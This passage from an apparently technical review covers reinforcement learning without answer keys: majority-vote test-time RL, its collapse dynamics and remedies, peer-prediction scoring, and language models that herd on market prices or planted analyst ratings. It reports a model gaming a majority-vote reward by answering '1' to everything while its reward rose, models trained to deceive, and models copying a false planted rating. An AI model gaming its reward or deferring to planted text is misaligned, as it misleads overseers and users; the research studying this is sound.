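A developer can sometimes get the same result from ordinary GRPO by increasing the bonus. If the bonus is added to quality and two answers always contribute equally to each other's bonus, multiplying it by 3 for groups of four, or by 7/3 for groups of eight, makes up for the lost share. No multiplier works for groups of two, because none of the bonus survives.

A multiplier also can't fully fix rewards that multiply quality by distance, as DARLING does. When a good answer and a mediocre one differ, the good one gets the larger bonus, so increasing the bonus also widens the gap between their rewards. In simulations with graded quality and distance, GRPO with the best bonus size that Gao and colleagues tried achieved 11% of the best possible result with groups of two, 89% with groups of four and 96% with groups of eight.

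*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) had already used a stronger penalty for repetition to train models to match a target distribution. Its reward is twice the gap between an answer's target share and its share among the other samples. With the group average subtracted, this reward slightly favors common answers. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, a model that should say yes 60% of the time would say it 65% of the time with groups of four, but only 60.2% with the groups of 64 that Arabi and colleagues used.

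They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that could usually state a distribution correctly but not sample from it. When told that a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time, it said heads with 68% probability. Training reduced this to 4%. On new GlobalOpinionQA questions and draws of colored balls, with the target shares stated in the prompt, training removed 80% to 92% of the error beyond what chance would produce. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 2.1 percentage points.

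### A varied set and an honest estimate

A set of answers can represent uncertainty well even if most of its members are not the model's best estimate. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, give an example in which the true value is 5 and a model predicts 3, 4 and 8. The prediction of 8 has the largest squared error, but it makes the set more balanced because 3 and 4 are both too low. Park and colleagues score the whole set with a proper scoring rule and reward each prediction by how much the score falls without it. By their formula, 8 and 4 each contribute 0.36, while 3 contributes 0.11.

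They compared this method with rewarding each prediction separately by its squared error, on tasks such as predicting a program's running time or a molecule's solubility. Ranges that should have contained the true value 90% of the time missed that rate by an average of 3 percentage points with their method and 42 with separate scoring. The final predictions also improved, but each was an average of 32 samples.

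A client who sees only one sample doesn't get this benefit. In the sales example, the model's beliefs center on 110, with a standard deviation of about 14. If its answers have the same spread as its beliefs, a single answer has an average squared error of 400, compared with 200 if the model always reported its honest estimate. Over many forecasts, the client would do just as well by assuming sales of 100 every time.

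Variety is a poor test of honesty. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that varied answers may reflect unsupported uncertainty instead of real disagreement, and that near-uniform answers can be right when people largely agree. It also distinguishes showing a user a range of views from matching how often people hold each one. A single reply could show the range by describing several views and how common they are, without choosing one at random.

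Gao and colleagues report that when asked for the single best first phone for a teenager, the GRPO model recommended the Pixel 7a in seven of ten attempts, while the Team-GRPO model named six different phones. The variety does users little harm if the six are about equally suitable. But if the model has good reason to think one is better, most users who ask once will get a worse recommendation than it could have given.

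## Training on the model's own majority answer

Many questions have no answer key. To train on them anyway, a developer can sample many of the model's answers to each question, treat the most common one as correct, and reward the answers that match it. This rewards the model for agreeing with the consensus, whether or not the consensus is right.

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced this method under the name test-time reinforcement learning. "Test-time" means the model trains on the questions it will be tested on, without seeing the correct answers. For each question, they sampled 64 answers and took the most common final answer as the label. They then trained on 32 of the 64 with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 if an answer matched the label and 0 otherwise.

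### The original results

The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training on three sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500) and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
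| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Part of the gain comes from consistency. If a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and its errors are spread thinly over many other answers, it can go from 40% to 100% on that question by always giving its most common answer. But trained models also became more accurate than their own initial majority vote. On AMC, single answers from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were right over 20 percentage points more often than the untrained model's majority answers. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved almost as much as when Zuo and colleagues trained it on the correct answers.

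The method improved accuracy less on harder questions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved from 26% to 71% on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, but only from 22% to 39% on the hardest.

### One update by hand

Suppose a model samples eight answers to a question, five of them A and three B. Each A gets a reward of 1 and each B gets 0, so the average reward is 5/8. Relative to that average, each A scores +3/8 and each B scores −5/8.

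The update changes each answer's logit by the product of the step size, the answer's share of the sample, and its relative score. With a step size of 1, which is unrealistically large but makes the change easy to see, A's logit rises by 5/8 × 3/8 = 0.23 and B's falls by 3/8 × 5/8 = 0.23. If the model gave A 62.5% of the time before the update, it now gives A 73% of the time. The next sample will probably have a larger majority for A.

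This calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so the majority vote raises A's share to 73% whether or not A is correct. A checker with an answer key would produce the same update if A were correct, but would lower A's share to 51% if B were correct.

A model that always answers A may be reporting its best guess rather than herding. If the model gives each answer as often as that answer is likely to be right, a single sampled answer is right 0.625² + 0.375² = 53% of the time, while always answering A is right 62.5% of the time. The method does harm when the model has information that favors B but still answers A most often.

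### Collapse onto one answer

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, prove that if a developer keeps maximizing a majority-vote reward on a question, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1. If that answer is wrong, the reward still rises as the model gives it more often. They also point out that a model could get the full reward by answering "0" to every mathematics problem.

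*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, ended up answering "1" to nearly everything after training on its own majority answers. Its average reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought training was going well. But its accuracy fell from 44% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose answer is 1.

### A race that ends early

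The collapse result describes average updates, but real training uses small samples, in which the majority answer can differ from the model's most likely answer. If a model answers A 45% of the time and B 55%, A wins a vote among eight samples about 39% of the time, counting ties as half. When two answers are close in probability, a few such votes early in training can make the less likely answer the more likely one, and the reward then favors it.

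Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate the probability that the runner-up answer wins. They define the gap between the two leading answers as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Random votes raise and lower the gap, and the reward widens any existing gap, so early random changes affect the outcome most. When the step size is small, the probability that the runner-up wins equals the probability that a normally distributed random shock exceeds the initial gap.

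The standard deviation of this shock is proportional to the square root of the step size. For two answers and eight samples per update, the formula gives about 0.49 times that square root, or 0.16 at a step size of 0.1. A model that starts at 52% to 48% has a log-odds gap of 0.08, about half a standard deviation, so the runner-up has a 30% chance of overtaking the leader.

| Initial split | Runner-up's chance, step size 0.1 | Runner-up's chance, step size 0.02 |
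|---|---|---|
| 50% to 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% to 48% | 30% | 12% |
| 55% to 45% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 60% to 40% | 0.5% | almost 0 |

This formula assumes that training can change each answer's logit separately. In a real network, the answers share parameters, so lowering a third answer's logit can also lower that of one of the two leading answers. The probability that each leader wins still follows a normal tail, but the two are no longer equally likely to win when they are tied, and the shift may favor the runner-up. Without accounting for this effect, Hwang and colleagues would have had to inflate the step size by a factor of 12 to 40 to fit the results.

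They tested the theory on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, using 500 ten-option questions for each of three models: Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning. In most runs, a model trained on one question until it gave one letter a probability of 95%.

Before training, they measured how changing one letter's logit would affect the others, simulated the race, and fixed their predictions. These predictions had Brier scores 0.06 to 0.08 better than those of a statistical model they later fitted to the actual winners. The predicted probabilities ranked the questions well but were not perfectly calibrated.

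They also trained models on sets of 2 to 64 questions at once and continued some of these runs for 300 steps. In those runs, 1,792 questions reached the 95% threshold, and no other answer later overtook the winner on any of them. Training on many questions together made the outcome less predictable from the initial ranking. In sets of 64, the initial leader won 68% of the time, compared with 83% when questions did not share parameters.

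An upset can correct a mistake. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the leading letter was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions. But the vote cannot selectively favor upsets that correct mistakes. Hwang and colleagues did not test models that reason at length before answering, and the results may differ for them.

### What an average can hide

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual mathematics problems through training. Across three models and two benchmarks, the models reliably solved 44.5% of the problems before training. They could initially solve another 21.6%, but their accuracy on those problems then fell. Only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved.

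The damage was concentrated in the weakest model. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost accuracy on 54% of problems and learned 0.2%. Its average accuracy still rose from 44% to 52%, because it became more consistent on problems it could already solve. Qwen3-4B lost accuracy on only 0.8% of problems and learned 0.4%.

Correct answers often won the vote early in training but lost it later. On the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the early votes but almost none in the last third of training. Lin and colleagues found that the majority answer changed often early on and then settled, and that accuracy fell only afterwards. A developer can therefore watch for a drop in accuracy without an answer key by tracking how often the majority answer changes from one step to the next.

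### Why wrong majorities can still improve a model

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that a model can surpass its own initial majority vote, even if training locks in wrong answers, because it trains on many questions at once. Every question changes the same parameters, so an update that improves the reasoning on one question also affects the others. When they combined 64 or more questions in an update, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question.

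Updates from the other questions can therefore outweigh the update from a wrong label. In the first batch of the main training run, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

Training on the majority answer works only if the errors on different questions are unrelated. If 100 wrong labels each push the parameters by one unit in unrelated directions, their combined push is about 10 units. If they all push in the same direction, it is 100. Correct labels share a direction, so in a large batch their combined push outgrows that of unrelated errors.

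Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct rewards in two ways. They flipped some rewards at random, and they flipped others by a rule that penalized the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones. They then compared the average update with the one from correct rewards. In the table, 1 means that the two updates point in the same direction, 0 that they are unrelated, and a negative number that they conflict. (Estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of noise.)

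| Rewards | Share wrong | Agreement with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 20% | 1.01 |
| Flips by length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Flips by length | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

Randomly flipping some rewards does little harm because correct answers still receive higher rewards on average. With 20% of rewards flipped, a correct answer receives 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.2. The difference shrinks from 1 to 0.6, which makes the update smaller but does not change its direction.

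The main training run used Qwen3-4B-Base, with 256 questions per step. After 20 steps, the accuracy of single answers on MATH-500 had risen by 24 percentage points with majority rewards and 26 with real answers. The gap was larger for the model's majority vote over 64 samples, which rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority rewards and to 84.5% with real answers. So majority rewards mostly taught the model to give its majority answer more consistently. They also corrected some mistakes. Of 66 difficult test problems on which the original majority was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after training, about three times as many as expected by chance.

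These results look much better than those of Lin and colleagues, probably in part because of how the questions were used. Wilson and colleagues drew training questions from a pool of about 29,000 and tested the model on others, so it had little opportunity to lock in an answer to any one question. Test-time training returns to the same few questions many times. Zuo and colleagues went through the 500 MATH-500 problems 10 times and the much smaller AIME set 80 times. Wilson and colleagues warn that errors may accumulate when a model keeps seeing the same questions.

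Sharing parameters can also spread mistakes. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) studies how questions trained together can collapse together, and derives the threshold number of questions at which this happens. The model that learned to answer "1" to everything made the same error on every question, so a larger batch would not have averaged it out.

### When the majority carries information

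The correct answer can win with less than half the votes. If a model is right 20% of the time and no single wrong answer appears more than 5% of the time, the correct answer will usually win a large vote. The most common answer is therefore most informative when a model's mistakes are scattered, as slips in arithmetic often are, and least informative when many reasoning paths lead to the same mistake, for example because the model misreads the question the same way each time.

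Taking more samples does not correct a mistake that many of the samples share. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, with the rest scattered. The correct answer wins the vote about 44% of the time with 8 samples, 33% with 64 and 4% with 1,000. A larger sample more reliably identifies the model's most common answer, which is wrong in this case.

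*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found mixed results from training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on its own majority answers to AMC problems. On some problems, the model recovered solutions that its initial majority contained and solved new ones. On others, it lost solutions it already had, which the paper attributes to repeatedly reinforcing a wrong majority.

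Zuo and colleagues give another reason why wrong labels do limited damage. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, its majority answer was correct on only 37% of problems, but 92% of the individual rewards were right. Most of the model's answers were wrong, and most of those wrong answers also differed from the wrong majority answer, so they correctly received a reward of 0.

That high figure is weak evidence of progress on the question itself. Suppose 17 of 100 answers agree on a wrong result, 10 are correct, and the other 73 are all different. The vote correctly marks those 73 as wrong, but training on it still makes the wrong majority answer more probable and the correct answer less probable. The correct answer's probability falls faster than that of each of the other 73, because the model gives it more often. If a model improves despite such votes, the improvement must come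 from other questions.

### Remedies for a false majority

One approach is to bring in outside evidence. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to turn each solution into a short computer program. If the program's output matches the solution's answer, that answer gets extra votes. In the example with five A's and three B's, suppose the check confirms two of the B's and none of the A's, and each confirmed answer counts as four votes. B then wins by 9 to 5.

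Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, compute rewards from the whole distribution of sampled answers. Each answer's reward depends on its share of the sample, adjusted for how certain the model was while writing it. They add a bonus for uncommon answers that the model gave confidently, and drop very rare answers.

In the 5–3 example, rewarding each answer by its share alone would still favor A, because A's reward would be 0.625 and B's 0.375. Dividing by the standard deviation would even make the update identical to the majority vote's, because it removes the size of the gap between the two rewards. Under the paper's formula, B's reward can exceed A's only if the model wrote the B answers with more certainty.

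*CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) chooses a consensus answer using the model's reasoning and confidence as well as the number of answers that agree. It connects matching answers, with stronger connections when their reasoning is similar and the model was confident, then finds the group whose members support each other most. If confidence is equal, a correct group of three can beat a wrong group of five only if its connections are more than (5 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 2 times as strong. This threshold falls as the model's confidence in the correct answers rises relative to its confidence in the wrong ones. Using either confidence or similar reasoning alone worked about as well as a plain majority vote.

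All three methods have results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so they can be compared on one model. The table shows accuracy in percent, first with a plain majority vote and then with the remedy.

| Remedy | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking with code | 15.8 → 20.8 | 48.9 → 50.9 | 73.0 → 74.6 |
| Whole distribution | 15.8 → 19.8 | 47.3 → 50.2 | 73.0 → 73.6 |
| Richer consensus | 20.0 → 18.9 | 47.3 → 48.9 | 71.7 → 77.0 |

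AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a change of five percentage points is one or two problems. Across 42 combinations of models and benchmarks, Mehrish and Vascon report that training improved on the untrained model by an average of 21.7 points, only 1.3 more than the 20.4 gained by majority voting alone.

Other remedies work during training. Lin and colleagues reduce the reward while the majority answer keeps changing, give a small reward to answers with sizable minority support, and often skip questions where a once-contested answer has become dominant. These changes raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 42.3% to 45.5% and cut the share of problems on which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse from 60% to 28%.

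Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, weight votes by the model's confidence at each reasoning step and hold separate votes in subgroups. They report relative gains of 13% on AIME 2025 and 8% on AMC. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, this method raised Llama's average from 24.1% to 29.6%, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored slightly lower with it than with plain majority voting.

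*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* rewards solutions whose intermediate steps point toward their final answer, because correct solutions tend to settle on an answer earlier than wrong ones. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained this way scored 68.2% on MATH-500, compared with 67.8% for majority voting and 67.4% for GRPO with real answers. *Don't Peek at the Answer* stops the reward from directly reinforcing the words of the final answer, so that only the reasoning changes. This prevented the collapse to "1" and kept accuracy close to that of training on real answers.

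Of these remedies, only the code checks add evidence from outside the model. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that refined forms of voting reduce the tendency to confirm mistakes but still depend on the model's own answers. These methods therefore can't correct a model that is consistently and confidently wrong.

### Rewarding agreement beyond chance

Economists have developed another way to reward advisors without an answer key, called peer prediction. It rewards an advisor for agreeing with others more than one would predict from common expectations, so an advisor gains little by matching a popular answer.

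Suppose two advisors separately investigate whether a product will meet its sales target. Each finds evidence for "yes" 80% of the time. When one finds "yes", the other does too 85% of the time. When one finds "no", the other also finds "no" 40% of the time.

If the judge simply rewards agreement, an advisor who found "no" does better by saying "yes", because the other advisor will probably say "yes" too. This is herding, and a developer would create the same incentive by training several models with different information to match their majority answer.

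Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a score that removes it:

score = log(probability of the other's answer, given this answer) − log(probability of the other's answer).

If both advisors say "no", each earns log(0.40/0.20) = 0.69. If both say "yes", each earns only log(0.85/0.80) = 0.06. Any disagreement costs 0.29. The table shows what an advisor can expect when the other is honest:

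| Evidence found | Report | Chance of agreement | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 40% | +0.10 |
| No | Yes | 60% | −0.08 |
| Yes | Yes | 85% | +0.01 |
| Yes | No | 15% | −0.14 |

Honest reporting is now the best strategy in both cases. An advisor's report in effect selects a forecast of what the other advisor will say, and because the logarithmic score is proper, the best forecast to select is the one that matches the evidence. Subtracting the second term doesn't change which report is best, because that term doesn't depend on the advisor's report.

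The judge in this example must know how often the advisors' findings agree. Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) doesn't require this knowledge. It asks each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, and an answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. The main part of the score is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares. A second part rewards accurate predictions.

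Suppose 60% of people say Sydney is the capital of Australia and 40% correctly say Canberra, so a majority vote would pick Sydney. Those who say Sydney expect 90% to agree with them. Those who say Canberra know the mistake is common and expect 70% to say Sydney. The average prediction for Canberra is about 16%, well below its actual 40%, so Canberra scores +0.95. Sydney scores −0.30 because people expected it to be more popular than it was.

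### Uninformative agreement

Peer prediction has more than one equilibrium. If the judge in the sales example never updates her probabilities, both advisors could always say "no", and neither would gain by deviating. Each would earn 0.69 every time, far more than the 0.03 they would average by answering honestly.

A judge that learns how the advisors really answer closes this loophole. Once it knows that both always say "no", one answer no longer helps it predict the other, and the score is zero. Qiu and colleagues therefore also reward the judge, itself a language model, for accurate predictions. They show that no equilibrium gives an advisor a higher reward than the honest one if all advisors and judges share the same prior beliefs. When their priors differ, honesty is still approximately optimal if the group of advisors and judges is large and varied enough.

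Always giving the same answer is still an equilibrium, but it scores lower than honesty. If every advisor swapped "yes" and "no", that would also be an equilibrium, and it would score exactly as high as honesty because their answers would predict each other equally well. Something outside the score therefore has to establish what the words mean.

Peer prediction also needs advisors with different information, so it would add little to training on samples from a single model. Once a judge knows how often the model gives each answer to a question, one sample provides no further information about the next, and every answer scores zero. The method also does not correct a wrong answer that all the advisors sincerely believe, which matters if different models have learned similar errors.

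Qiu and colleagues tested the method on questions from 85 subject areas, with language models ranging from 135 million to 405 billion parameters. In one experiment, they took an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive and trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, favoring the answer with the higher peer-prediction score in each pair. This restored most of the model's lost truthfulness, even though the judge had only 135 million parameters.

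They also compared peer prediction with asking a language model to grade the answers directly. Direct grading did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were over 100 times larger than the judge. Because these experiments used models trained to deceive, they don't show whether peer prediction would favor a correct minority over an honest but mistaken majority of language models. That would depend on whether the minority's answers help to predict the majority's, as they did in the Canberra example.

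## Language models that forecast with a market price or analyst consensus in view

Developers use a majority vote when a question has no answer key. For a question about the future, a prediction market's price can stand in for the answer until the outcome is known. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens trades at 60 cents, the price implies a probability of about 60%. A developer can train a model to match that price or show the model the price before it answers.

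### Outcomes and prices as training targets

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, given all the information available to a model, but the market price is 60%. The table compares three ways of scoring the model's forecast.

| Model's forecast | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Squared distance from the price (lower is better) | Expected lead over the market's Brier score (higher is better) |
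|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2200 | 0 | 0 |
| 65% | 0.2125 | 0.0025 | +0.0075 |
| 70% | 0.2100 | 0.0100 | +0.0100 |
| 80% | 0.2200 | 0.0400 | 0 |

Training on the outcome favors the honest forecast of 70%, while training on the market price favors 60% and so penalizes the model for using information the price doesn't reflect. Scoring the model by its lead over the market still favors 70% because, as in the rain example, subtracting a rival's score doesn't change which forecast is best.

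Outcomes are a noisy reward signal. If the event happens, an honest forecast of 70% scores 0.07 better than a herding forecast of 60%. If it doesn't, the honest forecast scores 0.13 worse, so the reward favors herding on 30% of such questions. The honest forecast's average advantage is only 0.01, and it would take about 340 independent questions for that advantage to reach twice its standard error. The market price gives the same signal every time and is available immediately.

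Matching the price is harmless if the price already reflects all the model's information. Suppose a model can't tell two equally common kinds of question apart. The market prices one kind at 50% and the other at 90%, and both prices are accurate. A model trained to minimize its squared distance from the price will answer 70%, which is the correct estimate given its information because 70% of the events will happen. The prices are also less noisy training labels than the yes-or-no outcomes, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points instead of 46. Matching the price does harm when the model has information that the price lacks, or when the market makes systematic errors that the model can learn to copy.

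*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that training a model only on market prices makes it hard to outperform the market, and recommends training on both prices and outcomes. Combining them reduces the noise but keeps part of the bias. If the squared errors against the price and the outcome count equally in the example, the best forecast is 65%.

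The paper also describes a 2024 approach that accepts a range of forecasts between the price and the outcome. If the price was 60% and the event happened, anything from 60% to 75% counted as correct. If the rule works the same way when an event doesn't happen, a forecast of exactly 60% always counts as correct, and copying the price becomes the safest strategy.

### Small models trained to match Polymarket

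In the Oxford thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) used GRPO to train small Qwen2.5 models on market prices for the 512 yes-or-no questions with the highest trading volume on Polymarket. For each question, another AI system with internet access wrote a short summary of relevant news. Each model received the question and the summary, and its reward depended on how close its forecast was to the current price.

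Levy measured how close a forecast *p* was to a price *m* by negative cross-entropy, *m* log *p* + (1 − *m*) log(1 − *p*). Higher values mean a closer match.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1.66 | −0.42 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for comparison | −0.62 | – |

Even a forecast that matches the price exactly scores below 0 on this measure. With natural logarithms, it scores −0.67 when the price is 60% and −0.20 when the price is 5%. Answering 50% to every question would score −0.69 whatever the prices were. So all three Qwen models started further from the market than a constant 50% would have been, and Claude was only slightly closer. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to avoid extreme forecasts. But the trained models finished well above −0.69, so they had also learned something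 about which events traders considered likely.

The thesis shows that a very small model can learn to infer what traders think from a few paragraphs, and do it better than a much larger model without this training. It doesn't show that the small model predicts events better than Claude, because the comparison didn't use the outcomes. This measure also couldn't have revealed a model that was better than the market. In the earlier example, a copy of the price scores −0.67, which is better than the −0.70 for the honest forecast of 70%.

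In a note added in October 2026, Levy reports that eight of the 1,024 summaries in the two main sets contained the current market price or a number close to it. Four of these were in the set behind the table, and they could have changed the gap between two models by at most 0.04, far less than the gap between Claude and the trained models. The small models' advantage did depend on how little information they had. When Levy supplied longer summaries, Claude improved much more than they did.

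Levy chose prices partly because of a simulation using grade-school math problems with answers from 25 to 75. Levy trained three copies of a small model on them. The first earned more reward the closer it came to the correct answer. For the second, Levy treated the correct answer as a probability and replaced it with a random outcome, so 40 became 100 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. The third earned a reward only for using the right format. After 512 problems, the first copy was right about 75% of the time and the third about 67.5%. The second, trained on random outcomes, averaged 65% over several runs and usually did worse than the third.

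This is good evidence that noise slows training, but weaker evidence for training on market prices. The first copy learned from the exact answer, which corresponds to a true probability, whereas a market price can be wrong. Levy's GRPO runs also divided rewards by their standard deviation, which distorts forecasts trained on outcomes. Levy now regrets this and considers the outcome-based results weaker because of it. Those results include an attempt to train on real events that ended with the models answering 50% to every question.

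### What outcome-trained models know that the price doesn't

Outcome training can work with more data and a better method. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions and about 100,000 synthetic ones, using the Brier score as the reward. Their best version did not divide by the standard deviation and averaged seven forecasts per question. They tested it on 1,265 later questions and gave it news headlines from before each forecast date.

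| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Same model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained model | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Levy describes these results as weaker than the thesis's own and attributes the difference to noise in outcomes. But the two projects measured different things. Turtel and colleagues scored their model against actual outcomes, and by that measure it beat o1, a much larger model.

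The market was clearly more accurate than the trained model. To test whether the model's forecasts still contained information that the price didn't reflect, Turtel and colleagues simulated buying one share on every question. They bet on the event if the model's forecast was above the price, and against it otherwise. They added one cent per share for fees. The bets cost $433 and made a profit of $52.

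Almost all the profit came from questions with prices between 40% and 60%, where the bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When the market was very confident, the model did no better than chance. At a price of 50%, an 11.8-point edge means a forecaster using the model's information could have reported about 62% for the side the model favored, improving the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.236. Training on prices would have penalized the model for these useful disagreements.

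Not all of this knowledge came from training, since bets by o1 and the untrained model also made money. The simulation may also overstate profits. Turtel and colleagues excluded only markets with no trading, so some prices may have been out of date.

### Showing a model the price

A model trained on outcomes can still make forecasts close to the market price if it sees the price before answering. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts made with and without the price. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to search the web and forecast Polymarket events, hiding the price and using the Brier score as the reward. They then tested it against four larger models, including Claude Opus 4.5, on 265 later questions.

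Without the market price, Afifi and colleagues' model scored 0.254 and Opus 0.256, both slightly worse than the 0.250 for a constant forecast of 50%. The questions were hard because the researchers had left out any with a price below 10% or above 90%. The market scored 0.189. When the models could look up the price, their forecasts all moved toward it and they scored between 0.186 and 0.215, but none reliably beat the market. Without access to the price, scores were worse by 0.055 to 0.075 for the larger models and by about 0.04 for the trained model. These differences were much larger than any gain from training.

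Moving toward the price was therefore mostly good judgment. If a model's own research adds little, its honest estimate will be close to the price once it knows the price. Scoring the model on outcomes gives it no incentive to forecast closer to the price than that estimate.

It is less clear whether the models moved too close to the market price. The profitable bets in the study by Turtel and colleagues suggest that a forecaster should give its own research some weight when the price is near 50%. A researcher could check this with the slope test used on stock analysts.

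*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) reports each model's lead over the market as Alpha. GPT-5.5 had an Alpha of −0.071, so the market's forecasts were considerably more accurate. A model that copied the market price would score zero and appear to beat GPT-5.5 without making any forecasts of its own. Afifi and colleagues therefore hide the price when they compare models.

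### Earnings forecasts that start from the analysts' average

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, gave 13 language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters the section of a company's quarterly report in which managers discuss the results. The full dataset covered 45,964 reports that US companies filed between 2001 and 2024. The models forecast the next quarter's earnings per share in two ways, by stating a number directly and by adjusting the analysts' average forecast.

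| | Direct forecast | Adjustment to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Share within the range of analysts' forecasts | 41.1% | 59.5% |
| Average position among analysts (percentile) | 43.4 | 54.3 |

Starting from the average made the forecasts more like analysts' forecasts but less accurate. The mean absolute error against reported earnings rose by 10.798 (Wang and colleagues give no unit).

The mean error is unlikely to describe a typical company in dollars per share. The instructions limited adjustments to 3 in either direction, so an adjusted forecast can miss by at most 3 more than the analysts' average does. If the models kept to that limit and the unit was dollars, the analysts' average must have missed quarterly earnings by at least $7.80 per share. A few companies with very large per-share figures could produce such a mean, and so could a problem with units.

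The effect looks milder on measures that are less sensitive to extreme cases. The adjusted forecasts beat the median analyst 1.2 percentage points more often than the direct ones, a statistically insignificant difference. They beat the best analyst 7.4 points less often, as one would expect, since a forecast near the middle of the group is rarely the closest to an unusual result.

The experiment is also a weak test of whether models herd on their own, because the prompt for adjustments told them to stay close to zero unless the report contained strong evidence. The models had also seen the analysts' average when they gave direct forecasts with full information, so the two methods differed in instructions and format but not in information.

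Even then, the models often moved far from the consensus. About 40% of the adjusted forecasts fell outside the analysts' range. An adjustment of zero would always have stayed within it, because an average can't lie outside the numbers it averages. The models also disagreed about the direction, with average positions ranging from the 30th to the 75th percentile of analysts.

### Planted ratings

Herding is easier to detect when the consensus is false. Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, collected 8,868 analyst reports on individual companies, each of which opened by rating the stock bullish, neutral or bearish. They asked 19 language models to give their own rating after reading one of three versions of a report: the original, one without the opening sentence, or one with a false rating in that sentence. The rest of the text, about 4,000 tokens on average, stayed the same.

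The models gave the false rating in 11% to 60% of cases, averaging about 38%. Some of these matches would have occurred anyway, because a model may disagree with the analyst and happen to prefer the planted rating. GPT-5 gave the false rating in 34% of cases. When it saw no rating, it disagreed with the analyst on about 13% of reports, so coincidence can explain at most 13 of those 34 percentage points, and the planted sentence must account for at least 21. The last column applies this calculation to five models.

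| Model | Agrees with the analyst, no rating shown | Agrees with the analyst, rating shown | Matches a false rating | Minimum effect of the false rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 95% | 34% | 21 points |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 80% | 91% | 36% | 15 points |
| Mistral 7B | 79% | 96% | 60% | 39 points |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 57% | 78% | 56% | 13 points |
| Gemma 7B | 88% | 98% | 11% | 0 |

Gemma's agreement rose by ten points when it saw the analyst's real rating, yet it may have ignored the false ratings entirely. It could have used the rating to settle doubtful cases but rejected one that contradicted the rest of the report. Mistral followed false ratings more than half the time. How much a model herded was not strongly related to its size.

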